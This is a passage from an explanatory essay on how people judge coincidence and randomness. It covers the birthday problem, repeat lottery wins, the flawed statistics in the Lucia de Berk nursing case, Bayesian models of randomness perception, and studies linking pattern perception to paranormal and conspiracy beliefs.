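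In most real coincidences, people also have many features to compare. Suppose that strangers at a party compare ten unrelated things about themselves, and that any two people have a 1 in 365 chance of matching on each. With eight people, there is an even chance that at least two of them will match on something. The twins who had both married a Linda and then a Betty had thousands of details to compare, and Johansen and Osman point out that the story leaves out the details that differed.

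### Guessing half the number of categories

In 1995, Robert Matthews and Susan Blackmore asked 120 people how large a group would have to be for coincidences such as a shared birthday to be likely. *Why chance is no coincidence* (Wilkie, 1995) reports that most thought a shared birthday would take about half as many people as there are days in the year. When told that England had about 5,000 secondary schools, most thought it would take 2,500 randomly chosen people for a better than even chance that two had attended the same one. The square-root rule gives an answer of 85 people.

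People apparently expect the number needed to grow in proportion to k, but it grows with the square root of k, so their error is larger for rarer matches. They overestimate the number by a factor of eight for birthdays and 29 for schools, and the same rule would overestimate it by a factor of more than 400 for a match with odds of one in a million. Matthews had already argued in *The law of credulity* that intuition becomes less accurate the more outlandish the coincidence seems.

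The proportional rule has the right form for a different question, which is how many people one would have to meet for an even chance of finding someone from one's own school. The answer is about 0.69 × 5,000, or 3,466. Johansen and Osman describe a common explanation of the birthday error, that people think about matches with their own birthday and overlook all the pairs that do not include them. This fits the answers, although half of k is too low even for matches with oneself.

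People who meet at a real party also often come from the same area or the same kind of background. Such a party needs fewer than 85 guests for two to be from the same school, and the match is then partly caused by what the guests have in common.

Blackmore suggested that belief in the paranormal may arise from underestimating how likely coincidences are. Her *Psychic Experiences* mentions a 1985 study by Blackmore and Troscianko in which believers did worse than sceptics on various tasks. But according to Johansen and Osman, believers in a large survey that Blackmore published in 1997 estimated probabilities as accurately as non-believers.

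### Winning the lottery twice

Diaconis and Mosteller called the general principle the law of truly large numbers: "With a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen." *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* quotes their calculation that something that happens to one person in a million each day happens 250 times a day in a population of 250 million, and close to 100,000 times a year. Newspapers report a few of these cases and ignore everyone to whom nothing happened.

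In October 1985 Evelyn Marie Adams won $3.9 million in the New Jersey lottery, and about three and a half months later she won another $1.5 million. Lottery officials put the odds at 1 in 17.3 trillion, according to The Press' *Millionaire winner lucky again* (1986). Those odds are about right for a person named in advance who buys one ticket for each of two particular draws. Players had to match six numbers from 1 to 42, and a single ticket has about a 1 in 5.2 million chance of doing that.

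Adams bought many more than two tickets. Time magazine reported that she was buying 100 a week after her first win. In 16 weeks she would have bought about 1,600, which gave her roughly a 1 in 3,300 chance of a second jackpot. She was also only one of many past winners who might have won again. If a thousand former winners each bought ten tickets a week for a game with the same odds, they would buy 3.64 million tickets over seven years, and the chance that at least one of them won again would be about 50%.

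Johansen and Osman report James Hanley's estimate that the odds change from 1 in a trillion for one particular person to 1 in a million for anyone, anywhere. Even 1 in a million seems too low for a double win by anyone, anywhere. PhillyVoice's *N.J. couple wins $3 million lottery prize* (2025) reported that a New Jersey couple won $3 million on a scratch card in November 2025 after winning $1 million in April, and officials quoted odds of 1 in 2 trillion. A month later, Newser's *Couple's 2nd Lottery Win Defies 24-Trillion-to-1 Odds* (2025) described a British couple who had won £1 million for the second time. These were different games with smaller prizes than Adams's first, but people regard such events as the same coincidence.

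Counting the opportunities does not always make an event unremarkable. In 2009 the Bulgarian lottery drew the same six numbers in two successive draws, and the sports minister ordered an investigation. David Hand points out in Scientific American's *Math Explains Likely Long Shots, Miracles and Winning the Lottery* that n draws contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could match, as in the birthday problem. For a lottery that draws six numbers out of 49 twice a week, this gives an even chance of some repeat within about 42 years. But each draw has only one chance to match the draw just before it, at odds of 1 in 14 million, and there are only 104 draws a year. Two hundred such lotteries running for 50 years would have only about a 7% chance of producing a successive repeat. The minister had some reason to be surprised, even though the number of lotteries in the world makes the event far less extraordinary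 than it seems.

### Other people's coincidences and one's own

Ruma Falk found that people sometimes allow for these opportunities without being told to. Her experiments from the early 1980s showed that people who read stories of coincidences are not very surprised by them. Falk (1989) suggests in *Judgment of coincidences* that readers see each story as one of many things that could have happened. People find their own coincidences more surprising, which Falk calls an egocentric bias. *Psychic Experiences* adds that irrelevant details also make a coincidence seem more surprising. Each extra detail makes the exact event less probable but doesn't reduce the number of other events that would have been just as striking.

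People are partly right to find their own coincidences more surprising than other people's. If something happens to one person in 10,000 each year, it will happen to about 100 people in a city of a million, and one of them may well tell the story. A particular resident would wait thousands of years for it, on average. But people are wrong to count only that event, because a lifetime contains a huge number of meetings, phone calls and dreams, and thousands of other matches among them would have been equally striking.

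### The case of Lucia de Berk

In March 2003 a court in The Hague sentenced the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk to life imprisonment for murdering or trying to murder patients. The case began at the Juliana Children's Hospital, where she had been on duty during a series of incidents, roughly meaning emergencies in which a patient needed resuscitation. Investigators then looked at two wards of the Red Cross Hospital, where she had also worked. The prosecutor asked Henk Elffers, a legal psychologist, whether her presence at the incidents could be due to chance. He concluded that the probability of this was 1 in 342 million.

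Elffers assumed that an incident was equally likely on every shift and that incidents were independent. For each ward, he calculated the chance that a nurse with as many shifts as de Berk would be present at as many incidents as she was, or more. The counts in the table are the ones he used, as given by Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*.

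| Ward | Shifts | De Berk's shifts | Incidents | Incidents during her shifts | Chance of at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 | 1 in 9 million |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 73 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 | 1 in 14 |

Elffers multiplied the first figure by 27, the number of nurses on that ward, because any of them might have come under suspicion. This raised it to 1 in 335,000. He then multiplied the three results to get 1 in 342 million.

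Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, explain why the last step is wrong. Suppose a nurse works on 100 wards and has an ordinary record on each, so that half of all nurses would do at least as badly. Multiplying the 100 probabilities of one half gives about 1 in 10³⁰, although nothing unusual has happened. By this method, any nurse who changes jobs often enough will look guilty.

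They also question the factor of 27. If a man in Da Costastraat, a street in Leiden, wins a lottery, one can calculate the chance that someone in his street, in Leiden or in the whole province would win. These chances differ enormously, and none is the correct one. Similarly, Elffers could have counted the nurses in the hospital or in the country. With 100,000 nurses instead of 27, the 1 in 9 million for the children's ward would become about 1 in 90.

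Later calculations combined the shifts and incidents from all three wards instead of multiplying probabilities. In Elffers's data, de Berk worked 201 of 1,734 shifts and was present at 14 of 27 incidents. The chance of this is 1 in 3.8 million if all nurses face the same risk on every shift.

Gill and colleagues dropped the assumption that all nurses are alike. The nurse decides when to call a doctor, and nurses differ in confidence and experience. Some also work more nights or weekends, when patients may be at greater risk. The researchers assumed that each nurse has her own rate of incidents, drawn from an exponential distribution, which has many low values and a few high ones. An average nurse with 201 shifts would then expect m = 201 × 27 / 1,734 = 3.13 incidents, and the chance of at least 14 is

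(m / (1 + m))¹⁴ = (3.13 / 4.13)¹⁴ ≈ 0.021

or 1 in 49.

*Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) kept Elffers's assumptions but used corrected data from the philosopher Ton Derksen, who had challenged the verdict. In these data, de Berk was present at only six of 20 incidents.

| Calculation, with the wards combined | Chance for one nurse | Expected number among 27 such nurses |
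|---|---|---|
| Elffers's data, all nurses alike | 1 in 3.8 million | 0.000007 |
| Elffers's data, nurses differ | 1 in 49 | 0.56 |
| Derksen's data, all nurses alike | 1 in 44 | 0.61 |

Neither of the last two rows is a definitive answer. The exponential distribution implies that, for two nurses chosen at random, there is a two-thirds chance that one has at least twice the other's rate, and nobody had measured how much nurses' rates vary. Derksen had also removed the incidents that the court did not attribute to de Berk, which Gill and colleagues say makes no statistical sense. The calculations still show that the original figure depended almost entirely on assumptions that nobody had checked.

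Besides the figure, the evidence included weak toxicological findings in two cases and diary entries about a secret and a compulsion, which the prosecution interpreted as sinister. An appeal court convicted de Berk of seven murders and three attempted murders in 2004, and said that it had left the statistical calculations out of its verdict. Gill and colleagues reply that the verdict still relied on the idea that her presence was "very improbable". After new medical evidence emerged, the courts retried the case and acquitted her in 2010.

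### Selection in a Bayesian analysis

Bayes' rule avoids the argument over whether to count 27 nurses or 100,000. The prior probability that a particular nurse is a murderer depends on how common murderers are among nurses. A larger group is more likely to contain a murderer, but it also contains more people who could be the murderer, so the prior for each nurse stays the same. This prior is hard to estimate, though Gill and colleagues think there are good arguments for making it low.

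The likelihood ratio must account for how investigators collected the data. In de Berk's case, they relied largely on the memories of people who knew she was under investigation. They discarded incidents that had happened outside her shifts and relabelled others without clear reasons. Even an innocent nurse would then appear to have been present at too many incidents, because her presence helped determine which incidents counted.

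A simple model shows how much this matters. De Berk worked 13.8% of the shifts on the children's ward. Suppose that investigators were r times as likely to record an incident if she had been on duty. If she was innocent, each recorded incident would fall in her shifts with probability 0.138r / (0.138r + 0.862). The table gives the chance that all eight did. It also assumes prior odds of a million to 1 against guilt and, as generously as possible to the prosecution, that a guilty nurse would certainly produce this record.

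| How many times as likely investigators were to record an incident when she was present | Chance of the record if innocent | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 1 in 7.6 million | 7.6 to 1 for guilt |
| 5 | 1 in 655 | 1,500 to 1 against |
| 20 | 1 in 9 | 114,000 to 1 against |
| They recorded only incidents when she was present | 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 against |

The figure in the first row differs slightly from Elffers's 1 in 9 million because this model allows two incidents in one shift. In the last row, the record is certain whether she was guilty or innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the data don't help decide between them. A full analysis would also have to account for differences between nurses and for some natural emergencies still occurring during a murderer's shifts.

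The same correction applies to other coincidences that people notice because they are striking. Newspapers would eventually report a double lottery winner whether or not the lotteries were fair, so the news that somebody has won twice is almost no evidence of cheating.

*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, published by the Royal Statistical Society in 2022, gives guidance on such cases. It was produced by the Society's Statistics and the Law Section, which grew out of a working group set up after Sally Clark, an English mother, was wrongly convicted of killing her two sons. The Society calls on all parties in such trials to consult professional statisticians and to use only appropriately qualified expert witnesses. The calculation above suggests a further safeguard: the people who decide which deaths are suspicious should not know who was on duty. The problem also arises outside the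 Netherlands. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) discusses de Berk's case alongside that of Ben Geen, an English nurse arrested in 2004 who also received a life sentence.

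## Are these judgments errors or sound inferences?

Griffiths and Tenenbaum defend people's judgments of randomness by arguing that when experimenters ask how probable a sequence is, people instead judge what produced it. A similar distinction mattered at Lucia de Berk's trial, where Elffers calculated how improbable her record was by chance, but the court needed to know how probable it was that she was guilty.

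The defence claims that people are judging the source, that their judgments follow the likelihood ratio, and that the regular processes they have in mind are common in the world. Even if all three claims are true, whether the judgments are rational may depend on what "rational" means. A judgment can be rational because it gives the correct probability, because it is as confident as the evidence warrants, or because it comes from a habit that usually gives good results. A judgment can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a roulette player who avoids numbers that have just come up is wrong about the probabilities but loses no more on average than anyone else.

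### Asking which sequence is more likely

Misunderstanding the question does not seem to explain all of these errors. Dagnall and colleagues asked which of HHHHHH, HHHTTT and HTHHTT was the most likely result of six coin tosses, and offered "all equally likely" as a fourth answer. *Paranormal beliefs and cognitive function* (Dean, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) reports that people still made errors on problems of this kind. In a study described in the same review, 36% of believers in the paranormal and 20% of sceptics did not recognise that throwing ten dice once and throwing one die ten times are equally likely to give ten sixes.

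The error also persists when people are paid to avoid it. Reimers and colleagues paid participants for choosing the string more likely to appear, but the participants' choices still depended mostly on how balanced and irregular the strings looked.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum could reply that people replace the experimenter's question with one that matters more in everyday life. This plausibly explains the error, but a person who says that HTHHTT is more likely than HHHHHH has still given a false answer, and would lose money on average by paying extra to bet on it.

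People also make mistakes when judging whether a sequence came from a random source. Lopes and Oden's participants often failed to detect a source that alternated more often than chance would produce. Those who knew how that source behaved did better, which suggests that the others were comparing chance with the wrong alternative.

### Criticisms of Bayesian models

A good fit between a model and people's answers is weak evidence for the second claim if the researchers could adjust the model freely. The stack automaton has seven adjustable parameters, and the weight on mirror images differed greatly across three fits to the same students' judgments. The scores for the bomb maps also needed heavy compression before they matched the randomness ratings. Some compression is unavoidable when people answer on a short scale, so the compression doesn't prove that people underrate strong evidence,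 but it does mean the ratings cannot show that their confidence is right.

Psychologists have made similar complaints about Bayesian models of the mind in general. Jones and Love argued in 2011 that the models have too few constraints, because researchers rarely measure the environment that a model assumes and pay little attention to how the mind processes information. As a result, they argued, the explanation depends mostly on which hypotheses the researchers choose, and Bayes' rule adds little. Bowers and Davis went further in 2012 and compared the models to just-so stories. They argued that researchers can change the priors, the likelihoods and the assumed penalties for errors until a model fits, and that simpler models usually predict the data just as well.

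Griffiths and three co-authors replied to Bowers and Davis that year, saying that the critics had misdescribed what the models are for and had not tested the approach against a specific alternative. They regard Bayes' rule as a framework for working out what follows from assumptions, so an experiment can refute a particular model without refuting the framework.

This reply is reasonable, but it makes the framework's success less informative. Particular models should be judged by whether they make predictions that could fail. The model in the hidden-toss experiment did well by this standard, because it was fitted to one group's guesses and predicted another group's judgments. However, Reimers and colleagues predicted people's choices well using balance, alternation and complexity, without any Bayesian inference. Jones and Love's complaint about the environment can be addressed more directly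 by measuring the environment.

### Patterns in photographs

In an early attempt to link subjective randomness to natural scenes, *Subjective Randomness and Natural Scene Statistics* (Schreiber and Griffiths, 2007) reduced samples from 62 photographs to black and white grids of 16 by 16 cells and measured how often neighbouring cells matched. On average, a cell matched 2.99 of its four neighbours, which is an alternation rate of about 0.25. If people's idea of a regular process comes from such scenes, frequent alternation should look random to them.

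Twenty-five people judged whether a random process had produced each of 20 grids. The share who said yes correlated at 0.87 with the model's predictions, although the researchers had not fitted the model to anyone's answers. However, the model used only pairs of neighbouring cells, so a perfect chessboard received its highest randomness score.

Hsu, Griffiths and Schreiber avoided this limitation in *Subjective randomness and natural scene statistics* (2010) by counting whole patterns on a smaller grid. According to *Exploring Human Cognition Using Large Image Databases* (Griffiths, Abbott and Hsu, 2016), Hsu and her colleagues took 4.9 million patches, in seven sizes from 4 to 256 pixels across, from 62 photographs of trees, flowers and shrubs. They reduced each patch to a 4 by 4 grid of black or white cells and counted how often each of the 65,536 possible patterns appeared.

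The frequency of a pattern in the photographs served as its probability under a regular process. Every pattern has a probability of 1/65,536 under chance, so a pattern that made up one patch in a thousand would favour a natural scene over chance by about 66 to 1. Seventy-seven people judged 100 of the patterns, and the share who called a pattern random correlated at 0.75 with the prediction.

The 100 patterns all had equal numbers of black and white cells, and the researchers had chosen them to cover the range of predictions evenly. Selecting patterns this way can make a correlation look stronger, so *Natural scene statistics mediate the perception of image complexity* (Gauvrit, Soler-Toscano and Zenil, 2014) repeated the experiment with 100 patterns drawn at random. Its pattern frequencies came from 100 Wikimedia Commons pictures of animals, buildings and other subjects. The correlation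 with 100 new participants' judgments fell to 0.56.

They also compared the frequencies with estimates of algorithmic complexity. Complexity correlated at 0.36 with the judgments, but it no longer made a significant difference once the analysis included the frequencies. The frequencies remained important when the analysis included complexity. This supports the claim that people look for regularities common in the world, not for everything a short program could produce.

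The studies do not show how people acquired these expectations. People may have learned them from what they see, or evolution may have built them into the visual system. How often a pattern occurs in the world is not the only influence on whether people notice it. Griffiths and Tenenbaum found that students used mirror symmetry when they saw a whole sequence at once, but made little use of it when they saw one toss at a time. The frequencies in the world were the same for both groups, so the difference must come from memory or perception.

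The photographs are also a poor guide to coin tosses. Neighbouring points in a landscape often belong to the same object, but successive tosses have no such connection, so an expectation that is right in most situations can still be wrong for a coin or a roulette wheel. Expecting streaks is more reasonable in basketball, where the corrected analysis found some evidence of a hot hand, although fans seem to exaggerate it.

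### Why evidence for a fair coin is weak

Even a perfect judge would find it hard to recognise randomness. Williams and Griffiths (2013), in *Why Are People Bad at Detecting Randomness?*, explain that a fair coin is a special case of a coin of unknown bias, whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Because that chance might be close to one half, an unknown coin is also fairly likely to produce any result that a fair coin is likely to produce. But it can easily produce results that a fair coin almost never does.

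The next table uses their formula to calculate the evidence from 20 tosses.

| Heads in 20 tosses | What the result favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fair coin | 3.7 to 1 |
| 8 or 12 | Fair coin | 2.5 to 1 |
| 6 or 14 | Unknown bias | 1.3 to 1 |
| 4 or 16 | Unknown bias | 10 to 1 |
| 2 or 18 | Unknown bias | 263 to 1 |
| 0 or 20 | Unknown bias | 50,000 to 1 |

Evidence for a fair coin grows slowly with more tosses. Fifty heads in 100 tosses favour a fair coin over one of unknown bias by 8 to 1. Eight heads in a row favour the coin of unknown bias by 28 to 1, and it would take about 1,270 tosses, split exactly evenly, to give equally strong evidence for a fair coin.

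Williams and Griffiths ran three experiments to test whether this explains people's mistakes. In the first, 120 students each judged 50 sequences of 40 coin tosses. One group decided whether the coin was fair or had some other chance of heads. Another decided whether it landed heads 30% or 70% of the time, which is much easier because the two coins usually produce very different sequences. A third group chose between the same two coins, but its sequences gave evidence only as strong as the first group's. For example, 20 heads in 40 tosses favour a fair coin over an unknown one by about 5 to 1, and 19 heads favour the 30% coin over the 70% coin by about the same amount.

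The students who chose between the 30% and 70% coins with ordinary sequences were the most accurate. The other two groups did not differ significantly from each other. Weak evidence was therefore enough to make the task hard, even for students who did not have to think about randomness.

The experiment is also a good test of whether judgments follow the likelihood ratio, because the instructions specified both hypotheses and left no parameters to fit. Among the students who looked for a fair coin, the share who called a sequence biased correlated at 0.94 with the probability given by Bayes' rule. Students also took longer to judge sequences that provided weaker evidence.

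The second experiment, with 200 people, separated the effect of judging randomness from the effect of overlap between hypotheses. Some participants distinguished a fair coin from one that lands heads 80% of the time, and others distinguished a 40% coin from a 70% one. Two harder versions replaced the 80% coin and the 70% coin with a coin that could have any chance of heads. People were less accurate in the harder versions, but whether one of the coins was fair made no significant difference.

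In the third experiment, students judged sequences with ten heads and ten tails. Some judged whether a "random" or a "non-random" process had produced each one, without any description of either. Others judged whether the source tended to repeat or alternate. Again, the two tasks were about equally hard when the evidence was equally strong. To measure the evidence, Williams and Griffiths assumed that people expect non-random sources to repeat more often than they alternate. Their analysis therefore explains why people make many errors, but the bias that makes people favour alternation is an assumption of the analysis.

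Weak evidence doesn't fully explain why people see patterns in random sequences. Suppose half of a set of 20-toss sequences come from a fair coin and half from coins of unknown bias. A judge who always chose the more probable source would call only 12% of the fair coin's sequences biased, but a third of the biased coins' sequences fair. This judge would miss real biases more often than see false ones.

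If people instead chose each answer about as often as it is probable, so that a 30% chance of bias led them to answer "biased" 30% of the time, they would misjudge 31% of the sequences from each source. As a group, the students behaved much like this. Williams and Griffiths acknowledge that always choosing the more probable answer would be more rational. They suggest that people may have only a rough sense of the evidence, or may differ in how much of it they require. They also say they are not making a strong claim that people are rational.

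### When seeing too many patterns pays

Williams and Griffiths suggest that a readiness to see patterns may be useful if finding a real one is valuable and a false alarm does little harm. The limit on evidence for a fair coin strengthens this argument. Suppose that fair and biased coins are equally common, and that missing a real bias is four times as bad as wrongly suspecting a fair coin. Twenty tosses can favour a fair coin by at most 3.7 to 1, so the best policy is to act as if every sequence of that length came from a biased coin.

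This argument is about actions and doesn't make the corresponding belief correct. After ten heads in 20 tosses, this person should act as if the coin were biased while believing that it has a 79% chance of being fair. Williams and Griffiths offer the idea as a possibility for future research, and did not measure the consequences of the two kinds of error in everyday life. These consequences also vary. Checking a noise in the bushes takes a moment, but de Berk was wrongly imprisoned because of the suspicion that her shifts were no coincidence.

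### Belief in the paranormal

Seeing meaning in chance events might lead people to believe in telepathy or secret plots. In 1985 Susan Blackmore and Tom Troscianko proposed that believers in the paranormal underestimate how many correct guesses chance alone would produce, which they called a chance baseline shift. Someone who expects too few correct guesses of coin tosses by chance will take an ordinary score as a sign of special powers. Believers did worse than sceptics on some of the study's probability problems.

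Later studies of whether paranormal belief is linked to poor reasoning about probability gave mixed results. Dean and colleagues found 71 studies of paranormal belief and mental abilities, 17 of them about reasoning. In one, believers made more errors on three of six kinds of probability problem. Another found a difference between believers and nonbelievers on two of four tasks that involved making up random sequences. About half the studies of probabilistic reasoning in general found a link with paranormal belief, but the link with judgments of randomness was more consistent. In two studies, Dagnall and colleagues gave people several kinds of problem, and only errors about random sequences predicted paranormal belief.

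The quality of the evidence limits these conclusions. Researchers registered their plans in advance for only two of the 71 studies. The median study reported 30 significance tests, and only 12 studies corrected for multiple comparisons, so some of the links are probably false positives. Dean and colleagues also suggest that believers' poorer results on many different tasks may have a common cause in attention and mental control. If so, misjudging chance would not produce the belief.

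Most studies also could not show whether believers are worse at distinguishing patterns from noise or just more inclined to report a pattern. Müller and Hartmann (2023) separated these two possibilities in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*. They showed 723 people 200 noisy grey images each, asking half to look for faces and half for houses. They discarded two images because the noise happened to look like a face.

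People with stronger paranormal beliefs were slightly worse at distinguishing pictures from noise, and they more often reported a picture where there was none. They did not spot more of the real pictures, so they were not simply saying yes more often. The effect was small. If the typical false-alarm rate was 22%, someone whose belief score was one standard deviation above average would have a rate of about 24%.

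The share of images that contained a picture mattered much more. It was 50% in the first half of the experiment and either 25% or 75% in the second, and participants knew which. The false-alarm rate was 15% when pictures were rare and 26% when they were common. Bayes' rule requires people to expect more pictures when pictures are common, and believers adjusted to the change as much as sceptics did.

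### Belief in conspiracy theories

The evidence about conspiracy theories is more contradictory. Dieguez, Wagner-Egger and Gauvrit (2015), in *Nothing Happens by Accident, or Does It?*, tested whether believers have a low prior for randomness, meaning that they consider chance an unlikely explanation before they see any evidence. In three studies, believers and non-believers judged strings such as XOOXOXOOOOXX in the same way, even when the alternative to chance was malicious interference by a person. Both groups' judgments also agreed well with estimates based on algorithmic complexity.

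van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017), in *Connecting the dots*, found the opposite. They had a website generate a random series of 100 coin tosses with exactly 50 heads, divided it into ten sets of ten, and asked 264 Americans to rate each set from "completely random" to "completely determined". The more determined people thought the tosses were, the more they believed in well-known conspiracy theories (a correlation of 0.37), in an invented one about the energy drink Red Bull (0.44) and in the supernatural (0.38).

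The two results may be compatible, because the studies measured different things. All of the tosses in the second study were random, so it measured how willing people were to call a random series determined, not how well they distinguished random series from regular ones. In a follow-up with 223 people, van Prooijen and colleagues told some of them to look for patterns in the tosses. These people saw more patterns, but their belief in conspiracies and the supernatural was no higher. This is evidence against the idea that seeing patterns directly causes such beliefs, although one short exercise may be too little to change them.

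In a third study, people looked at nine abstract paintings. Those who saw more patterns in Jackson Pollock's irregular paintings believed more in conspiracies and the supernatural, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.36. Seeing patterns in Victor Vasarely's geometric paintings had no such link with conspiracy beliefs, and people who saw fewer patterns in them believed more in the supernatural. Van Prooijen and colleagues conclude that only seeing imaginary patterns is linked to stronger belief.

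Careless answers could explain part of this result. Someone who ticked boxes at random would report too many patterns in Pollock, too few in Vasarely, and more supernatural belief than average, since most people scored low on that scale. Such a person would also claim to know paintings that hardly anyone recognised. Supernatural belief did correlate with claimed familiarity with the paintings (0.56), more strongly than with seeing patterns in Pollock. The researchers suggest instead that believers may overestimate their knowledge.

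Newer studies have not settled the matter. Hartmann and Müller (2023), in *Illusory perception of visual patterns in pure noise*, found that people who saw objects in pure noise were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about COVID-19. In their larger study of 723 people, they found no significant overall link between such false alarms and conspiracy beliefs, but there was a link when 75% of the images contained a picture.

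Misjudging chance is too common to explain by itself why only some people believe in telepathy or secret plots. Most people, believers or not, think HTHTTHTT is more likely than HHHHHHHH. This shared tendency might make such beliefs easier to acquire, but something else must explain who acquires them. One candidate is a high prior for a particular kind of hidden cause. Someone who thinks that governments often deceive the public will need less evidence to accept a new conspiracy theory, but has no reason to see patterns in a string of Xs and Os.
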